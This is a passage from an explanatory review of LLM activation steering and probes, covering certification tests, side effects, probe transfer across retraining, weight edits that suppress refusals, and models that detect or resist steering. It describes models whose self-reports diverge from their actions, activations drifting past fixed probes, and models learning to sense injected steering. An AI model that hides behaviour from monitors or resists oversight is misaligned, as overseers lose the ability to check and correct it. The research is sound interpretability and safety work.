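1. Reachability: does the setting, at its normal strength, bring the readout close enough to the target?
2. Reversal: if the developer starts from a prompt that already has the target behaviour and applies the opposite setting, does the original behaviour return? To pass, the result must be at least twice as far from the target as from the original.
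3. Dose response: does the readout rise steadily as the overall strength, or dose, goes up?
4. Feedback: can a controller that sees the current readout reach several different targets by adjusting only the dose?
5. Preservation: do the model's predictions on other prompts stay within the limit?
6. Reuse: does the setting work on prompts that played no part in choosing it?

The feedback controller is simple. For multiple-choice questions it starts at a dose of zero and makes up to 12 updates:

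new dose = old dose + 0.15 × (target − current average readout)

If the target is 2 and the readout is 0, the first dose is 0.3. The controller measures again and continues from there.

### Ninety-nine per cent or two

The most informative experiments use humanities and science questions from MMLU with Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Each question has an original version and a changed version in which the correct answer swaps places with a wrong one. The readout is the score of the letter that was correct in the original minus the average score of the other three. The setting must make the model respond to the changed version as it would to the original.

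The results depend mainly on where the directions come from. A paired direction is the difference between the activations for the two versions of the very question under test. An averaged direction is the mean of such differences over other questions, and is the only kind that a developer could prepare in advance. The results for Coverage-Driver on new questions, in eight runs per subject, were:

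| Test | Humanities, paired | Humanities, averaged | Science, paired | Science, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the target | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Runs that reverse | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Runs that rise steadily with the dose | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Targets reached with feedback | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 7 of 48 |

Six of the 48 humanities targets needed no change in the first place, so feedback with averaged directions achieved almost nothing. The method for choosing sites mattered much less. Taking the sites with the largest individual effects did about as well as Coverage-Driver on these questions.

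In the dose results for averaged directions, the runs that did not rise steadily fell steadily, three of the eight for humanities and four of the eight for science. Increasing the dose therefore had a consistent effect within each run, but in nearly half the runs it was the opposite of the intended one. The cause is probably the lack of agreement that Braun's team measured. The correct answer moves from C to A in one question and from B to D in the next, so the differences point in different directions and mostly cancel out when averaged. The direction that remains depends on which questions were in the sample.

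Zhang also tested the choice of sites separately from the rest of the setting. Sites that Driver-OMP chose on one set of questions recovered about 99 per cent of the required change on new questions when Zhang refitted the strengths, but about 2 per cent when everything stayed fixed, including the strengths and averaged directions.

The first figure is less impressive than it sounds. The refitted strengths used the targets for the new questions, and the directions were paired ones. Adding the whole of a paired difference at a site gives

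old activation + (partner's activation − old activation) = partner's activation

so the setting can copy in the activation of a version that already behaves as desired. This shows that the chosen sites carry the relevant information, which is useful for understanding a model. But it does not give a developer a setting for a question whose answer she doesn't know. The office assistant has the same problem, because for a new letter nobody has a matching letter from which to take a direction.

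Averaged directions did better where the behaviour is more similar across prompts. For sentiment in the small model GPT-2, a frozen setting moved the average readout on new prompts about 94 per cent of the way to its target. Yet no run passed the reachability test, which compares prompts one by one, because some prompts overshot and others fell short. These errors partly offset each other in the average. The results also varied widely between runs.

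Attempts to control refusal in Qwen3-1.7B failed in another way. The readout compared the scores of words that often open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with those of words that often open a helpful answer, such as "Sure". In all 48 runs, the readout rose with each increase in dose, but no run reached the target or passed the reversal test.

### Measured side effects

Most of the settings also changed predictions that they were supposed to leave alone. On 32 MMLU questions, the average KL divergence was between 0.11 and 0.50 for the humanities settings and between 0.12 and 0.58 for the science settings, against a limit of 0.001. If two tokens are equally likely, a divergence of 0.001 moves one token's probability from 50 to about 52 per cent, and a divergence of 0.11 moves it to about 72 per cent. The median divergence was only 0.05 to 0.06, because drastic changes on a few questions raised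 the average.

The sentiment settings averaged 0.006 to 0.012, much closer to the limit but above it in every run. Only one of the three refusal settings met the limit, in four of its eight runs, and no refusal run reached its target. So no setting in these tests passed both checks, and the paper does not report a full certificate for any of them.

These figures probably overstate how much damage is unavoidable. The multiple-choice and refusal experiments left out the formal method's penalty for side effects and its limit on energy, so the search did not penalize settings that disturbed other prompts. The preservation questions were also the same kind as the multiple-choice targets, and the settings used each preservation question's own paired direction. A fairer test would apply the full method and check it on unrelated text.

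A developer also can't tell from divergence on one token how much worse the model's work will be. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes an earlier measurement that is easier to interpret. In some cases, steering worsened a model's answers to complex questions as much as halving the computing power used to train it would have. According to the paper, many studies of steering either don't measure such losses or measure them in ways that make them look small. It suggests running shortened versions of standard tests and checking how well the steered model still predicts good ordinary text.

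### What a model says and what it does

A vector that works on every prompt of one kind may have no effect on prompts of another kind. A developer who wants a cautious model could steer it and then ask it whether it takes risks, which is easier than observing how it acts. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's answer would match its behavior.

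They steered four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games from psychology, in which a player flips cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward until they choose to stop or they lose. They measured the models' self-descriptions with two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take particular risks. They applied the same vector at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires, so differences in the prompt could not hide a change in the model.

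They made the vectors from several kinds of material:

- descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a general personality that often goes with risk-taking
- the model's own choices in a game, with no written description
- instructions for a game, such as to flip as many cards as possible

An effect counted only if it was clearly larger than those of random directions, by at least 3.5 times their standard deviation.

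Vectors from descriptions of people changed the model's questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed how it played the games in none of 40. Vectors from the model's own choices changed its play in all 16 tests, with a median effect 42 times the standard deviation for random directions, but had little effect on its questionnaire answers. This pattern held at strengths from half to eight times the normal one. If a developer steers a model with a vector from a description of a cautious person, the model will probably describe itself as cautious but play the games as before.

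Vectors from instructions seemed to be the exception, since they affected the questionnaires in 24 of 32 tests and the games in 11 of 16. But much of their effect on the games came from cues about quantity. A vector from "flip as many cards as possible" may simply make the model favour larger numbers. When the researchers removed 12 directions for such cues from the vectors, only 32 per cent of the effect on the games remained, and they could no longer distinguish it from the effect of random directions. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent of their effect after the same removal, but a vector of this kind learned from one game kept only 7 per cent of its effect in the other.

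The directions that affect the games and those that affect the questionnaires are close to perpendicular, and removing one kind from the other leaves at least 92 per cent of the effect. This makes it possible to control the two separately. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a behaviour direction *B* with a self-report direction *S*, each scaled to length 1:

*v* = normalise((1 − *β*)*B* ± *βS*)

Self-reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91 per cent of cases with the plus sign, but with the minus sign they moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For example, a model could describe itself as more careful while taking more risks in the game.

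These results are some evidence against taking Hewitt's warning too far. Adding the directions mostly worked as the linear picture predicts, since the sum had both effects and reversing one part usually reversed its effect. But the researchers had picked directions that each strongly affected one measure and barely affected the other, and they counted a success whenever both measures moved the right way by any amount. Raising *β* from 0.3 to 0.7 also made opposite movements more common, from 66 to 87 per cent of cases, but weakened the effect on the games.

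The study covers one trait and single decisions in simple games, so a model's words may match its actions more closely for other traits. Until someone shows this, the developer of the office assistant needs to test a setting by giving the model letters to write and reading what it sends, not by asking whether it would ever send a customer's home address.

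## Do settings survive changes in the model?

A developer tests a setting on one version of one model, but companies regularly train their models further or replace them. If her directions and labels stop working when that happens, she has to collect examples, choose strengths and run her tests again. If she doesn't notice, a probe may miss home addresses for months.

### Old probes on retrained models

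Probes often still work after a model goes through ordinary further training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which had no chat training. Tsatsos then tested each probe, unchanged, on two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base on 800,000 samples prepared with its model R1. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the chance that a probe ranked a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 percentage points, and by −1.5 to +5.3 points on a second set of prompts.

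This is less surprising given how little of the separation a moderate rotation removes. Suppose that messages with home addresses average 5 units higher than other messages along the probe's direction. If further training turns the difference between the groups by 30 degrees, 5 × cos 30° = 4.3 units remain along that direction, which is usually enough to tell the groups apart. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation, slightly more than the 82 to 86 per cent expected from the rotation alone.

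Some of what survived may be superficial. On the second set, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they partly detect alarming language.

Reinforcement learning can do more damage. Tsatsos left it out because the available models had barely changed from their bases. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model as it trained on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting avoided only about half of the loss. The result is worse if developers use a fixed probe as a training target. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the model's activations can then shift across the old probe's boundary while a refitted probe still detects the concept.

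Whether a probe still works after the model changes also depends on which tokens it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for a text's authorship before and after post-training, the training that turns a base model into a chat model. When the probes read the text itself, *d*′, the measure of separation that Braun and colleagues used, fell by no more than 0.10 in 94 per cent of combinations of model and layer. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even refitted probes did worse after post-training on at least one collection of texts in four of six model families. A probe that reads every token of the office assistant's draft may therefore last longer than one that reads only the final token of the prompt.

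SAEs have a mixed record when reused after a model changes. Tsatsos describes earlier work in which an SAE from the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat version's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01 per cent for an SAE trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly on an early Gemma model. In a later comparison of three other model families, old SAEs rebuilt the new activations 7 to 8 per cent less accurately, and their features stayed relevant but activated in different patterns. A developer who reuses an SAE should therefore also recheck its labels and thresholds.

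Methods that depend on particular weights seem to lose accuracy faster as the model changes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) took probes that predict a model's test results from early in its training and applied them at the end. Ordinary probes still scored about 0.75, where chance is 0.5. A probe built as a LoRA adapter fell from 0.67 to 0.56 as the weights it adjusts changed.

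### Steering after further training

There is less evidence about steering vectors, but some still work in another version of the model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning between the base, chat and maths versions of Qwen2.5. In most cases, a vector from another version gave a worthwhile part of the improvement that the model's own vectors gave.

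Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied steering that developers write permanently into the weights. To remove a behaviour with direction *d*, scaled to length 1, they change every matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

new *W* = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*

The matrix can then no longer add anything along *d*. In this way they suppressed refusals in five chat models (three of them completely along *d*, two with adjusted strengths), and in a separate experiment they strengthened a direction for short answers. They then trained the steered models further on ordinary data and measured how much of the effect was left:

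share kept = (rate before steering − rate after training) / (rate before steering − rate after steering)

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused 96 per cent of harmful requests before steering, 1 per cent after it, and 51 per cent after further training on example answers. The drop in refusals therefore shrank from 95 percentage points to 45, so 47 per cent of the effect remained.

On average, the effect on refusals fell by 69 per cent after training on example answers, but by only 2 per cent after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The two procedures used different data, so the results don't show which method weakens the effect less. Only about 0.1 per cent of the example answers were refusals, but they were enough to bring back much of the refusing. The brevity setting, which the examples rarely contradicted, kept 73 per cent of its effect on average, although in one model the effect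 disappeared.

Training had undone only 0.4 per cent of the edit to the weights on average, so the models must have learned another way to refuse. A developer who inspected the weights would find her edit almost intact, even though the model no longer behaved as she intended. Suppose the office assistant's firm writes a direction against home addresses into the weights and then fine-tunes the model on old letters. If one letter in a thousand contains a customer's address, the assistant might start sending addresses again.

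Glass and colleagues suspect that applying the old direction again would not help, because the recovered behaviour no longer depends on it, but they did not test this. They prefer to add vectors while the model runs, since a developer can compute a new vector after each round of training.

### Carrying labels to a different model

A successor model often has a new base model, not just more training. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which directions for detecting hidden misbehaviour carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. When the base changes, the developer needs a way to translate between the two models' activation spaces.

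*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) does this with a "concept atlas", a labelled set of about 16,000 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The aim is to label one model carefully and reuse the labels on many others.

1. They run the same 500,000 short texts through Gemma and the new model. For each text, they record the highest value that every atlas feature reaches, and the highest value of every number in the new model's activations.
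2. They find the rotation or reflection that best turns the first set of values into the second. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem.
3. They pick atlas features whose labels match a concept, and apply the rotation to get a direction in the new model.
4. They add this direction, multiplied by a strength, and rescale the activation to its original length.

Suppose the atlas has two features, London and chess. A text about London is (1, 0) in the atlas and (0, 1) in the new model, and a text about chess is (0, 1) in the atlas and (−1, 0) in the new model. A quarter turn maps the atlas onto the new model's space, so the direction for London in the new model is (0, 1). The method finds this direction without labels for which texts are about London. A text about a London chess tournament, which is (1, 1) in the atlas, should appear near (−1, 1) in the new model.

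The researchers tried this on models from four families, with up to 8 billion parameters. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they used it to search for 454 neurons with known meanings, and it ranked the right neuron first almost every time. For steering, they chose ten subjects, such as gardening and video games, and computed

score = 100 × (share of texts with the subject − share without steering) / (1 − share without steering)

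If steering raises the share of texts about gardening from 10 to 55 per cent, the score is 50. GPT-2 and a small Qwen model scored about 24. Steering one layer of Llama gave scores of 27 to 55, and steering five layers together gave 85.

In a separate comparison, the translated vectors scored 5.6 points lower on average than vectors computed in Llama itself. But computing those native vectors took only 136 to 171 AI-written texts per subject. A developer who needs only a few concepts could generate such texts for each new model and get slightly better steering. The atlas makes more sense for someone who wants to search thousands of concepts, because they would otherwise have to train and label a new SAE, whose features would differ even between two training runs on the same model.

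The scoring was also lenient. Puri and colleagues used the best strength for each subject and counted only whether the subject appeared in a 50-token continuation, so a high score doesn't mean the text was good or answered a question. The new model also inherits every gap and wrong label in the atlas. If Gemma's SAE has no feature that separates home addresses from office addresses, the translation can't supply one.

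*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) also used unlabelled text to transfer probes to new models, but only for detection. The simplest probes, which have no settings to tune, did at least as well as tuned classifiers. A closer match between the two models' activations did not guarantee a better probe.

### Can a model tell that someone is steering it?

Auditors who steer a model usually assume that it can't detect the interference. If it can, it may behave differently as a result. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether models at Anthropic can detect it, using concept injection. A researcher adds the vector for a concept such as "oceans" to the model's activations and asks whether it notices an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 answered yes and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials,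 according to *Introspection or entropy?*, a post that repeats the test on open models.

A strong push can make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything, so a "yes" may not be evidence of introspection. The post checks whether injection also raises the score of "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection. Naming the concept isn't conclusive either, since a model steered towards oceans tends to talk about oceans.

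Results from other models vary widely. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success by Lindsey's criteria at any strength or layer tried. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied the injection in its answers, although its middle layers carried clear signs of it. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work in AI, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. A single denial is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect an injection.

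In the review *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reran such experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller finds that other explanations account for much of what looks like introspection, and that this weakens the case for it. The most promising models belong to companies that don't let outsiders change the models' activations, so Shiller thinks those companies should have to show that their models are different.

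Models can learn to detect steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models on 500 injected concepts and tested them on 121 others. After training, the best one, another Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, detected 95.5 per cent of injections, up from 7.9 per cent, and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts correctly. None of the models reported an injection when there was none. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, got 100 per cent detection from a small model, but the skill carried over only slightly to other kinds of self-knowledge.

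The skill in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models was narrow in another way. When they tested one model on vectors made by other methods, it detected most of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference-of-means vectors it was trained on, but almost none of those made from principal components.

Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it, either. Researchers steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the training. When the steering was strong, the untrained models often wrote nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also had serious side effects, and one model complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1 per cent.

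### Models that correct themselves

Models can resist steering without such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they turned up an SAE feature for body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then stopped, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability, though with a stray reference to optics.

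When steered, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of trials, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its rate to 14.8 per cent.

Most of this self-correction seems to come from the model reading its own off-topic text rather than detecting the steering vector. The researchers had an unsteered copy of the model continue the off-topic openings. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those corrections succeeded. For the steered model in the same comparison, the figures were 2 to 3 per cent and about half. It is harder to explain why, after correcting itself, the steered model stayed on topic better than it did after an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered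 run. The wording of the correction may help, or the model may somehow counteract the steering.

These rates count only corrections stated in the model's output, so they miss cases where the model recovers without stating one. They also come from steering towards irrelevant subjects, so they don't measure how often a model would resist steering meant to keep it safe.

### Will steering stop working?

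The 2026 post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that simple steering vectors will fail as models improve. Models recover from weak steering and become incoherent under strong steering. If more capable models recover from stronger steering, the range of useful strengths will shrink and could eventually disappear.

The author tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models with the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" (a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the bird, and the author measured the damage from steering with five simple programming questions. The larger the model, the narrower the range of steering strengths at which it said "owl" but could still program. The largest models became incoherent before they said "owl". Two more questions, tried only on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

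This is a small test of an unusually hard task. The author suspects that larger models store well-known facts more redundantly, which would make it harder to produce a false answer but not to steer style or caution. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Llama 2 in which contrastive activation addition was also less effective in larger models. But their own comparison can't separate the effect of size from differences in design and training, and other results show the opposite trend. When Anthropic swapped one word's vector for another's, the swap worked more often in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 than in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

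Commenters on the post argued that it had tested only the crudest kind of steering, and that methods could improve along with models. One suggested steering more layers. Another was developing a method that uses gradients to adjust patterns in the weights, and reported no clear decline across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that richer methods might keep working longer, but objected that safety would then depend on researchers finding a better method each time the old one failed.
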